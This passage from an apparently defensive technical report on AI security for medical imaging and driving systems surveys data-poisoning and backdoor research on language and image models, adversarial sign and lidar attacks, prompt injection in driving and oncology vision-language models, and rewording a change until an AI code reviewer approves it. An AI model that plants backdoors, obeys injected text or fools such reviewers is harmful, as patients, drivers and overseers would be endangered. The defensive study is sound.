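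### Code written by AI tools

Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* reports that more than 80 per cent of embedded software developers surveyed by the security company RunSafe use AI for tasks such as writing code, testing or documentation. It also reports that AI-written code already runs in medical equipment and vehicles.

Measurements of how often such code is flawed vary widely. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) found that models failed 44 per cent of security-relevant coding tasks, almost the same as a year earlier. The best model, GPT-5.5, failed 32 per cent. Veracode sells code scanning, and it tested the models without security instructions, extra tools or human review. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven models, mostly older or smaller ones, 500 prompts each and found flaws in 55.8 per cent of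 the results on average. The rate was 87 per cent for integer arithmetic and 67 per cent for memory allocation, both of which a program uses to reserve space for a scan. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reports that about half of the working server programs that AI wrote in the BaxBench test were exploitable.

Measured flaw rates are lower in published code than in laboratory tests. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis that found a detectable weakness in 12.1 per cent of AI-attributed files on GitHub, with the highest rates in Python. The laboratory tests deliberately use tasks in which security matters, whereas many GitHub files have no security function, and scanners miss some flaws. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) attributes more than 75 per cent of the vulnerabilities in its sample to humans, and finds that AI adds fewer in languages close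 to the hardware. The paper suggests this may be because developers check AI code more strictly in those languages or seldom use it in critical places. A device maker cannot infer its own flaw rate from any of these figures, but they are high enough to rule out accepting AI code without review.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use AI agents, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code. To check the output, 63 per cent compared it with the requirements, but only 38 per cent relied on automated tests and 21 per cent on another developer, and 20 per cent logged or audited what the agent did. The survey was not limited to regulated companies. A device maker that went without automated tests, a second reviewer and logs would lack several of the records an assessor expects.

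Published accounts from regulated industries describe stricter practice, though most come from companies selling services. *What Is "Vibe Coding"*, from the medical device design firm StarFish Medical, applies the same verification, inspection and version control to AI-generated code as to any other code. It recommends AI for small, contained tasks that a person can easily review. ZEISS Digital Innovation likewise keeps full traceability and human review.

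*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Nine developers at the car supplier AUMOVIO used an AI assistant on production projects for two weeks. The assistant received the full text of the requirements each function had to meet. Developers could also run its rule checker themselves, on AI-generated code or their own, instead of relying on the AI to check its work. They named the checker as their most-used tool slightly more often than the writing and editing tools.

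The AI's C code had fewer coding-rule violations than the company's own production code, with 1.22 per function in the best configuration against 2.45. Zinovyeva and colleagues do not conclude that the AI's code was better, because the checker matched text patterns. The AI's code therefore scored well for testing every value again, even where an engineer had already ensured elsewhere that the value was valid. In C++, where the rules depended more on the company's own conventions, the engineers did better. The trial did not test whether the functions worked or whether someone could induce the assistant to write insecure code. Of the nine developers, one said the assistant's output always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time.

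A second AI can review the code to save time, but Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that two models from the same family may miss the same defect. They also cite an experiment in which attackers reworded the description of a harmful change until an AI reviewer accepted it, which worked in every case tested. A maker that uses an AI reviewer should therefore choose one independent of the code's author and have it judge the code without seeing the description. A qualified engineer should still approve each change, and the release file should include the prompts, the model versions and the analysis reports.

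## Protecting training data and models from poisoning

Code review and signed model files do not help if the training data are false. Manufacturers therefore need separate defences for their training data and for pre-trained components whose data they never see.

### How a few records change a model

Suppose the maker of the CT software trains its model on n = 40,000 scans, and an attacker alters m = 400 of them. The poisoned fraction is ε = m/n = 0.01, or 1 per cent. Training then searches for the weights θ that minimise

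(1 − ε) × L<sub>clean</sub>(θ) + ε × L<sub>altered</sub>(θ)

where each L is the average loss on that group of scans.

The damage depends on which scans the attacker relabels. If the 400 false labels are spread at random, each altered scan resembles many correctly labelled ones. Fitting the false labels would raise the first term by more than it lowered the second, so they have little effect. But if only 600 of the 40,000 scans show small bleeds and the attacker relabels 400 of those as normal, two-thirds of the small bleeds are mislabelled, and the model learns to classify small bleeds as normal.

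Some attackers want to *lower overall accuracy*, so they choose the altered records to maximise the trained model's average loss on ordinary inputs. Biasin and colleagues describe 2015 experiments on healthcare datasets in which added records reduced accuracy by as much as 24 per cent. Routine testing would reveal a drop of that size, but it could easily miss the attack on small bleeds, because a model that failed to detect any of them would lose at most 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy.

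A *backdoor* need not reduce accuracy at all. Write θ* for the weights that clean data would have produced, θ<sub>p</sub> for the poisoned weights, τ(x) for a scan x with the trigger added, and t for the score the attacker wants, such as one close to 0. The attacker has two aims:

f<sub>θp</sub>(x) ≈ f<sub>θ*</sub>(x) for ordinary scans

f<sub>θp</sub>(τ(x)) ≈ t for scans with the trigger

No clean scan contains the trigger, so the clean data do not contradict the false rule. Training can therefore reduce the loss on the altered scans while barely raising it on the rest, even when ε is tiny. A test on ordinary scans checks only the first aim, accuracy on those scans, which the attacker and the maker share.

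### Experiments on language models

The largest experiments concern language models, which learn from huge collections of text. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.001 per cent of the data, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content rose by 4.8 per cent, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks.

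Alber and colleagues simulated the attack, but an outsider could plausibly attempt it. NYU Langone, where members of the team work, describes how someone could hide false articles in the code of web pages before a scheduled collection of training text. The team also built a filter that compares a model's statements with a database of biomedical relationships, and it caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful output in a simulation. Such a filter needs written statements to check, so it would not help with a score for a CT scan.

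Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of an attack depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though those documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

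The pattern also held for fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a trained model with a smaller dataset. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 but kept the number of poisoned ones fixed, the attack's success hardly changed. A maker therefore cannot assume that collecting more data will dilute an attack.

These experiments assume that the attacker can already insert documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors planted early survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. The evidence that attackers can gain access to training data is better for web images. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that could poison 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60. The collection lists the images' web addresses, and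 the attacker changes what later downloaders find there. A device maker that builds on a model trained on such images inherits this exposure, even if it downloaded none of them itself.

### Experiments on medical images and road signs

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) poisoned a public set of 4,708 small chest X-rays by adding a white square to the corner of 1 per cent of them, about 47 images, and relabelling those images as normal. The trained model then classified 98.9 per cent of marked pneumonia images in the test set as normal. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 86.9 per cent, compared with 86.6 per cent without poisoning.

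This experiment assumes an attacker who can edit both images and labels. The trigger was also a conspicuous 3-by-3-pixel square on 28-by-28-pixel X-rays, which would correspond to a square about 55 pixels wide on a normal CT slice. A radiologist would notice that, but perhaps nobody will look at every training scan again.

The trigger can be much fainter. Developers can adapt a large pre-trained model by training a prompt, a short series of numbers that accompanies the names of the possible diagnoses, while leaving the model's weights fixed. An earlier attack that poisoned such prompts used noise too faint to see as its trigger and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied four pre-trained models for chest X-rays and tissue images. They moved the poisoned prompts and their triggers to other models and found that the backdoors still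 worked in some combinations but not in others.

The attack assumes fairly realistic access. The attacker either offers to train the prompt as a service or publishes a trained prompt in a public repository. Since the backdoor is in the prompt, the hash of the model file would still match the publisher's, so the maker has to record and check prompts as well.

An attacker can also tamper with a model's weights directly, without using false data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1 per cent of a language model's weights inserted incorrect biomedical facts while preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks. Even perfect records of the training data would not have revealed the change.

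Hospital staff may be able to poison training data without breaking into a system. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, point out that radiology technicians and research coordinators can add records to training data as part of their jobs. They describe an insider who slips 250 altered images into a set of one million, and they estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect an attack. The access is realistic, but the scenario is hypothetical. Souly and colleagues demonstrated that a near-constant number of poisoned samples can suffice in language models only, so the figure of 250 images in a million is an extrapolation.

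The classic demonstration for driving is BadNets from 2017, in which Gu and colleagues trained a classifier to read stop signs with a special sticker as speed limits. They controlled the training, as a dishonest supplier would. The recent survey *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* also mentions self-driving cars and a mislabelled stop sign, but only as an illustration. The success rate of such an attack on a whole car could be quite different, because a sign classifier judges a single image, while the motorway system captures each sign in many successive frames and may compare it with a map.

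### Provenance, access and labels

The first defence is a provenance record for every scan, showing which hospital and scanner it came from, who exported it, who labelled it and when. The maker stores separate hashes of the image and the label where the people who handle the data have no write access. It recomputes the hashes before each training run. If a label has changed without an approved entry in the log, training stops.

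For data from the web, the hash must be taken when someone reviews the image. A later download that does not match is then suspect, which defeats the $60 attack on listed addresses. Synthetic data need a different record. Greser (2024), in *Cybersecurity Framework for Synthetic Data in Training Medical AI*, considers systems that use such data particularly vulnerable to poisoning. An artificial scan does not come directly from a patient or scanner, so its record should identify the program that generated it and the real scans used to train that program.

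Hashing cannot detect poisoning that happened before the first hash. If a technician alters scans at the hospital and the maker hashes them on arrival, every later check will pass. The maker can reduce this risk by having hospitals sign scans at the scanner, the measure it has already chosen for scans in use. People add the labels later, so labels need a separate control.

*Dual approval* matters most for label changes from "bleed" to "normal", which could teach the model to miss patients with bleeds. The second radiologist should read the scan without seeing the first one's answer, because otherwise approval can become a formality. For road images, a second labeller would probably notice if a clearly visible motorcycle had no box around it. Dual approval fails if the two people collude, and it doesn't stop clean-label poisoning, in which the labels are correct.

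A random audit can find false labels that were already there. Suppose other radiologists re-read 2,000 of the 40,000 scans (5 per cent) and normally disagree with 2 per cent of the labels, or about 40. An attacker who had falsified 400 labels would add about 20 disagreements, which should attract attention, but one who needed only 40 false labels would add about 2, which nobody would notice. Counting disagreements for each labeller helps. If all 40 false labels came from a contractor who labelled 800 scans, that contractor's disagreement rate would be about 7 per cent instead of 2.

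### Screening the data

Automatic screening searches for records that do not fit. Tamang tested two established methods. Both first train a model on the suspect data and then examine its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each image. The *spectral* method finds the direction in which the activations of images with the same label vary most, then ranks those images by their distance from the average along that direction. *Activation clustering* splits the images with one label into two groups and flags the smaller group if it contains at most 35 per cent of them.

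On the chest X-rays, clustering found at least 99.5 per cent of the altered images at every poisoning level and raised no false alarms on clean data. It did much worse on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten equal classes. When Tamang altered 10 per cent of the photographs, clustering found none of them, the spectral method did little better than chance, and the backdoor worked 97.2 per cent of the time.

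The 35 per cent limit may explain this. If p is the poisoned share of the whole dataset and q the original share of the class that receives the false labels, the altered images make up p/(p + q) of that class afterwards. At p = 0.05 and q = 0.10 this is 33 per cent, just under the limit, and clustering found 96 per cent of the altered images. At p = 0.10 it is 50 per cent, so the altered images no longer formed a smaller group that clustering could flag. Counting the images in each class would have exposed this attack, because the class had doubled in size. The maker should therefore check how many scans each hospital delivers with each label before running more elaborate checks.

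Screening for duplicates also takes little effort. An attacker who has only a few suitable scans may submit many slightly changed copies of them, and a program can find these by comparing shortened fingerprints of the images. But follow-up scans of one patient also look alike, so a person has to decide which matches are suspicious.

The maker should not delete flagged records automatically. In two of five runs on clean photographs, clustering wrongly flagged at least 3 per cent of the set, or about 1,500 images. In a medical dataset, the unusual scans may show the rare bleeds that are most important for training the model. Tamang's attack used a fixed, visible patch and changed the labels, so the good results on X-rays do not show that the methods would detect faint triggers on correctly labelled scans.

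### Trusted test sets and trigger searches

A trusted hold-out set is a collection of scans that a separate team gathers, labels and locks away. If the maker draws it at random from the training data, it may contain the same false labels, in which case the poisoned model will appear to do well. Scans from hospitals that supply no training data are safer. The maker should report results for small bleeds separately, which would expose the attack on the 400 scans. A hold-out set does not reveal a backdoor unless it happens to contain the trigger.

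Verified examples can also help remove poisoned records, and *SAGE* (2026) proposes comparing training data with them for this purpose. Khan and colleagues used a small set of clean examples to learn a replacement for a suspect prompt, steering the replacement away from the original. This reduced the backdoor's effect more consistently than blurring or compressing the images, and largely preserved ordinary accuracy. The method repairs the prompt but does not remove a backdoor from the underlying model's weights.

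A *trigger search* examines the finished model and does not require the training data. For each possible output, a program looks for the smallest pattern that, when added to many different images, pushes them all towards that output. For example, if a classifier for 43 road signs has a smallest pattern covering about 15 per cent of the image for 42 of the outputs, but only 2 per cent for "130 km/h", the "130 km/h" output deserves investigation.

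The CT software offers less to compare, because it only distinguishes bleeds from normal scans. The maker could compare the pattern's size with that of an earlier version, if it trusts that version. A small pattern does not prove tampering. *Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that one pattern can mislead ordinary neural networks on a wide range of images. A search for compact patches may also miss other triggers, such as faint noise across the whole scan or a real object like a sticker on a motorcyclist's luggage. A clean result is useful evidence, but it does not rule out a backdoor.

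### Training on partitions and voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It assigns each training record to one of k partitions by a fixed rule that depends only on that record, trains one model on each partition, and has the models vote. Adding or deleting one record changes only one partition, so it can change at most one of the k votes.

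Suppose 250 models vote on a scan, 170 for "bleed" and 80 for "normal". An attacker who changes r votes can do most damage by moving them from the winner to the runner-up, which leaves at least 170 − r against at most 80 + r. The answer is safe as long as

170 − r > 80 + r, or r < 45

At r = 45 the vote is tied at 125 to 125. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class with the lower number. If "bleed" is class 0 and "normal" is class 1, a tie counts as a bleed, and the answer withstands 45 additions or deletions. If the winner had the higher number, it would withstand only 44. In general, the guarantee for a winner c is

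r = ⌊(n<sub>c</sub> − max<sub>c′≠c</sub>(n<sub>c′</sub> + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋

where n<sub>c</sub> is the number of votes for c, the term 1[c′ < c] equals 1 if the rival class has the lower number and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

If the rule assigns scans to partitions by their content, an altered scan may move from one partition to another and change two votes. The guarantee then covers only 22 altered scans instead of 45. The maker can restore the figure of 45 by assigning scans according to an identifier that the attacker cannot change, such as a number the scanner signs, so that each altered scan stays in its partition.

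*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not have misled the models without poisoned training data. Defenders do not need to know what the trigger looks like, which is a major advantage over screening and trigger searches. But the guarantee holds only when few records are poisoned. Tamang's attack used about 47 images in a much smaller dataset, and the example of 400 relabelled scans far exceeds the limit.

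Accuracy can drop substantially because each model sees only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this drop on a German benchmark of 39,209 traffic-sign images in 43 classes. The last column shows the number of changes to the training data that the answers for at least half of the test images could withstand.

| Attack covered | Partitions | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
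| Added or deleted images | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Added or deleted images | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Changed labels only | 50 | 97.1% | 25 |
| Changed labels only | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

More partitions made the first defence worse in both respects, because the individual models became too weak for their predictions to agree. The version for changed labels does better because it divides only the labels, so every model can learn from all the images. This version is sound only if nobody has altered the images.

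Training time is manageable. The 50 models in the first row took 2.64 minutes each, or 132 minutes in total on one graphics processor. Using the models is more demanding because every input must pass through all of them. If one model needs 0.2 seconds for a CT scan, 250 models need 50 seconds on the same hardware, which may be acceptable. With 250 models, a car camera that records 20 images a second would require 5,000 model runs a second.

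Later research has improved the method but has not removed its limits. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each record in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if its conjecture holds and the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

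Anything the models share can invalidate the guarantee. If all 250 start from the same pre-trained component, a backdoor in it could change every vote. This is a serious restriction for makers that build on pre-trained models. Even using the average brightness of the whole dataset to prepare each partition breaks the separation, a mistake that Levine and Feizi found in earlier code and corrected.

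A maker could also divide the data by hospital and train a separate model on each hospital's data. If there are 25 hospitals and their models vote 18 to 7, falsified data from any 5 hospitals cannot change the result, however many scans each has falsified. This would protect against the 400 relabelled scans if they all came from one hospital. It would not help if one contractor labelled the scans for all 25, and models trained on data from small hospitals might be too inaccurate to be useful.

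### Federated learning between hospitals

In federated learning, each hospital trains the shared model on its own scans and sends back only the changes to the weights, which a central server averages. The maker cannot inspect the images or labels, so it cannot use most of the defences above.

*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* cites work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which a single participant planted a backdoor in one training round. The shared model remained highly accurate on clean data, according to *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, so standard validation would not have revealed the attack. In a medical project, the attacker would have to take over a hospital's training computer. This is harder than relabelling scans but plausible, because attackers often get into hospital networks.

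Each participant also receives the shared model, which helps an attacker prepare adversarial examples. Fime and colleagues simulated five participants training medical image models and gave an attacker full access to the model at one of them. Images altered using that access severely reduced accuracy.

Plain averaging is weak because one extreme value can dominate it. Suppose four hospitals propose to change a weight by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, and a fifth proposes 5. The average is 1.016, while the median is 0.02. The server can use the median or limit the size of each update, which are both forms of robust aggregation. An attacker can respond by sending updates within the normal range over many rounds.

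Honest hospitals can also send harmful or unusual updates. *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting* lists scanner faults and poor calibration among the causes of harmful updates, and names differences in scanners and patients as a second obstacle. A children's hospital might send unusual updates because its patients are unusual, and a strict filter would remove what the model could have learned from them. To protect privacy, some systems encrypt the updates so that the server sees only their sum, which can make filtering impossible. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning in a federated system could go undetected for more than a year.

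The maker should test the shared model on its own trusted scans after every round and, if the privacy arrangements allow it, keep each hospital's updates. If performance on small bleeds suddenly falls, the maker can return to an earlier version and leave out one hospital's updates at a time to find the cause.

### Learning that continues after release

Each time the maker retrains the model on scans from the field, an attacker has another opportunity to add false ones. If an attacker adds 10 false scans each quarter, the total passes the voting guarantee of 45 in the fifth quarter, even though no single delivery looks unusual. The maker should therefore screen the whole dataset again before each release, not just the new scans.

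Further training on clean data may weaken an existing backdoor. Souly and colleagues observed a slow decline in the attack success rate, but its speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. A maker that suspects a backdoor should restart from clean data and an unaffected model instead of relying on the next update to remove it.

A model that changes its own weights at each hospital is much harder to protect. The maker tests and signs one version, and a few weeks later the hospital is using another that nobody has checked. Every site would need automatic defences, including a trusted test set and a way to restore the last approved weights. For the CT software, keeping the weights fixed between releases is the better choice unless continuous learning clearly benefits patients.

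### A minimum set of controls for the CT software

The following controls address data and model poisoning, both listed in Article 15(5) of the AI Act, and a small company could afford them.

| Control | Reason |
|---|---|
| Hash and sign scans at the hospital, and hash labels on approval | Exposes later changes and identifies every release that used a compromised source |
| Require two independent readings to change "bleed" to "normal" | One insider cannot teach the model to miss bleeds |
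| Re-read a random 5 per cent of scans and count disagreements by labeller | Finds false labels that entered before the first hash |
| Check label counts, near-copies and outliers for each hospital | Catches crude attacks cheaply, before the maker spends money on training |
| Keep a locked test set from other hospitals and report small bleeds separately | Overall accuracy can hide a targeted failure |
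| Record the hash of every pre-trained model and prompt, and run a trigger search on the finished model | The maker's data records do not cover training done elsewhere |
| Keep weights fixed between releases and repeat all checks after retraining | No untested version reaches a patient |
| Store untouched scans and labels offline | The maker can retrain if it discovers poisoning |

The table omits partition voting because it would probably make the software miss too many bleeds it would otherwise detect, and because the software builds on a shared pre-trained component. The maker could still train a separate model for each large hospital and compare their outputs before a release. If one hospital's model misses small bleeds that the others flag, radiologists should re-read that hospital's scans. Abtahi and colleagues propose a similar comparison between models, including older versions and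 other vendors' products, but nobody has validated it in clinical use.

An insider at a hospital could still defeat these controls by adding a faint trigger to a few correctly labelled scans before they are first hashed, if the search misses the trigger. The insider would also have to place the trigger on a later patient's scan. The maker should record this as a remaining risk and list the radiologist's own reading as the measure that limits the harm.

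## Protecting the system from manipulated inputs in use

A model trained on clean data can still fail if someone manipulates its inputs. The CT software gets its scans from a hospital network, and the motorway driving system takes its measurements on a public road, where anyone can put up a sign or point a laser.

### Bounded changes and physical changes

Researchers usually define an adversarial example as a bounded change to an input that raises the model's error. For an input x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

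max<sub>δ</sub> L(f<sub>θ</sub>(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker changes the input to raise L, the same loss that training lowers by changing the weights. The limit ε keeps the change to the input small. In tests on models that process images and text together, *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) allowed each value in an image to change by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels.

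Changing each pixel by a single intensity level can be enough to change a model's output substantially. Suppose that changing one pixel of a CT slice by one level moves the model's raw score by only 0.00002. If all 262,144 pixels change by one level, each in the harmful direction, and the effects add up, the raw score moves by about 5.2. Converted to a 0-to-1 scale, that shift lowers a score of 0.93 to 0.07.

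Finding the harmful directions is much easier with access to the model's weights. Chang and colleagues made a model follow a planted instruction in 94 per cent of attempts when they had its weights, compared with 3 per cent when they used random noise. Random noise worked in at most 14 per cent of attempts on a second model and about 1 per cent on a third. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives a maker some protection.

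On the road, the attacker cannot set individual pixels. A camera sees a sticker from changing distances and angles and in changing light, so one pattern has to work across many views:

max<sub>δ</sub> E<sub>t</sub>[L(f<sub>θ</sub>(t(x + δ)), y)]

Here t is a random view and E<sub>t</sub> is the average over all views. The limit on the change is also different, because a sticker covers a small area but can change it completely. A driver who notices the sticker may take it for graffiti. An attacker who alters a scan faces none of these difficulties, because the CT software receives the file exactly as the attacker saved it.

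### Road signs and production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car. The car's system consistently misread specially printed signs in real driving conditions. This result did not establish whether other cars had the same weakness.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks and tested them on four production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference. The attacks are meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign from a car's sign recognition system. The researchers had no access to the carmakers' models, so they prepared the attacks on public research models. They then drove each car past each sign three times. Of 30 combinations of attack, research model, sign and car, 28 failed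 every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent reported in the original papers for attacks transferred between models.

One likely reason is that three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it. The researchers showed these cars a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, and the cars still registered it when they drove past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If the attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, it hides the sign throughout with probability p<sup>n</sup>. At p = 0.9 and n = 6, that is 53 per cent.

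Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every attack and the car that missed signs had it. Differences between the research models and the carmakers' own models probably matter too, but outsiders cannot check this because the commercial systems are closed.

The same memory makes it easier to plant a false sign, since a single success is enough. At p = 0.1 and n = 6, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 47 per cent. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of one attack on research models whose weights the attacker did not have. After accounting for memory, the version that hides a stop sign succeeded in 12.4 per cent of cases, and the version that creates one succeeded in 64.2 per cent. They did not test signs altered to show a different speed limit. If the motorway system read 130 km/h instead of 80 in one frame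 and stored the result, it might keep the false limit until the next sign.

The 28 failures are only limited reassurance for carmakers. The two combinations that worked did so in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign detection. One used an attack with a reported transfer rate of only 18.9 per cent, so a production car can be more vulnerable than a research model. The tests also took place at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, and the attacks were several years old.

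Attackers can also use the road surface. Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported in 2019 that a few small stickers on the road made a Tesla using automatic steering move towards the oncoming lane. Another method is to project images, which leave no trace once the projector is off. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment in which a vehicle treated projected traffic signs as real.

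### Lidar spoofing at speed

In the first attempts to fool lidar perception, false signals alone were not enough. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers replayed recorded laser signals to a lidar, but the perception software of Baidu's Apollo driving system did not register an obstacle because the false points were too few and covered too narrow an angle to look like a vehicle. Later attacks were better adapted to the software. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) considers a false vehicle appearing 5 to 8 metres ahead, which could make a fast-moving car brake hard enough to injure its passengers.

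These experiments used stationary or very slow targets. In the other NDSS 2025 study, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues placed a device beside a private road and aimed it automatically at a lidar on an approaching car to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. At 60 km/h, the attack succeeded in at least 96 per cent of measurements until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian, which is roughly its braking distance excluding the driver's reaction time. Without the attack, the software detected the pedestrian every time at 20 to 30 metres.

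A person was driving that car, so the result concerns only detection. In a separate test, a small vehicle controlled by the open-source driving software Autoware and travelling at no more than 5 km/h hit an inflatable car that the attack had hidden. At up to 15 km/h, the same vehicle stopped in front of a wall that did not exist. Sato and colleagues found no major technical obstacle to an attack on a public road, though their equipment was expensive and they assumed a straight, flat road. They acknowledge that commercial driverless cars may have their own defences.

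Some newer lidars use pulse fingerprinting, varying the timing of their pulses and accepting only reflections with the matching pattern. Sato and colleagues adapted their attack to one of these lidars. The attack hid the pedestrian completely at distances above 40 metres, but succeeded only half the time at 20 to 30 metres. The result at the shorter distance is little evidence that the attack had an effect there, because the software missed the pedestrian about half the time without any attack.

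Some vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are, and *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents a practical attack on this function. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces how such an attack could make a car drift. One condition it lists is that lidar dominates sensor fusion. The motorway system's designers can remove that condition by giving its cameras, map and satellite positioning enough weight to override the lidar.

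### Driving models that read the scene

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in words. These models can interpret a handwritten detour sign that no programmer foresaw, but a written message can also act as a command to them.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, put misleading text into driving scenes to change the decisions of a driving system based on GPT-4o. On images they had not used to prepare the attack, the system made the intended decision in 82 per cent of attempts, compared with 2 per cent for the same scenes without the text. They then tested printed signs with a small robot car that had another vehicle in its path. The model directed the car to drive on in 88 per cent of cases with the sign on the other vehicle and 93 per cent with the sign beside it. In one case, the model's written reasoning included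 a possible collision but still cited the sign as evidence that driving on was safe.

This attacker needed no access to the model's weights, but knew its standing instructions and could test signs on it beforehand. The models were general-purpose models from 2024 that nobody had trained to resist such signs. Newer models may do better, but the problem had not gone away by July 2026. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026), from a contest in attacking driving models, finds that text placed in driving images remains an effective attack.

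A driving system cannot safely ignore all text, because it has to obey a real "road closed" sign. Chang and colleagues tested seven models, which either overlooked useful notices or followed misleading ones. In one comparison, GPT-5 followed no misleading text but acted on only 3.7 per cent of the useful notices. When Chang and colleagues had one model extract the text and a second decide whether acting on it made sense in the situation, six of the seven models followed at least 90 per cent of useful notices and at most 3.3 per cent of misleading ones. The seventh, DeepSeek, followed only 38 per cent of the useful ones.

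The motorway system in the running example has no such model. If its maker added one, the safest design would let written text make the car more cautious but never less. A false "proceed" sign could then not override an obstacle detected by radar, although a false "stop" sign could still halt traffic.

### Altered scans and false glucose readings

If an attacker adds faint noise to a scan, it affects only the software, and the radiologist can still see a brain bleed. A realistic forgery can deceive the radiologist too. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues used AI to add tumours to lung scans or remove them. Three radiologists who did not know about the manipulation misdiagnosed more than 90 per cent of the altered scans. If someone removed a brain bleed from a scan this way before it reached the archive, the radiologist's reading would no longer limit the harm.

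Insulin pumps that adjust the dose automatically depend on a stream of glucose readings. If a patient's glucose is 8 mmol/L, the target is 6, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 2, the correct dose is 1 unit. A false reading of 12 would make the pump give 3 units, and the patient's glucose would fall towards 2, which is dangerously low. The pump may deliver the dose before anyone checks it, so it needs stronger automatic protection than the CT software. Biasin and colleagues cite a 2022 study of manipulated insulin doses by Levy-Loboda and others, which also looked for signs of manipulation in patterns over time.

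### Instructions hidden in medical images

Vision-language models can also describe medical images, but text inside an image can mislead them. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including CT scans, ultrasounds and images of tissue samples. They made 594 attempts to get four models to overlook the cancer, putting instructions either in the accompanying text or in an image. Some of the text in the images was too small or too faint for a person to notice easily.

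| Model | Lesions missed without attack | Lesions missed with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The models missed many lesions even without an attack, so none of them was fit to diagnose cancer alone. Clusmann and colleagues tried to stop the attacks by telling the models to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and combining both methods. None of these defences worked for three of the models, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the ethical instruction reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 64.8 to 27.8 per cent.

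Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested the same idea on surgical video with four other models. With misleading text visible throughout the clips, the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 80 to 50 per cent, and that of Qwen 2.5-VL fell from 70 to 16 per cent. Text denying any bleeding made the models miss real bleeding, and text reporting bleeding made them report it where there was none. Asking the models to reason step by step helped Qwen 2.5-VL but made GPT-o4-mini-high worse.

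More capable models have since replaced most of these, so a maker would have to test the version it intends to use. The CT software's current model only computes a score and cannot follow written instructions. If the maker added a vision-language model to draft reports, a sentence hidden in a scan could change the draft. The draft should therefore not influence the score or the order of the reading list.

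### Authenticated data links

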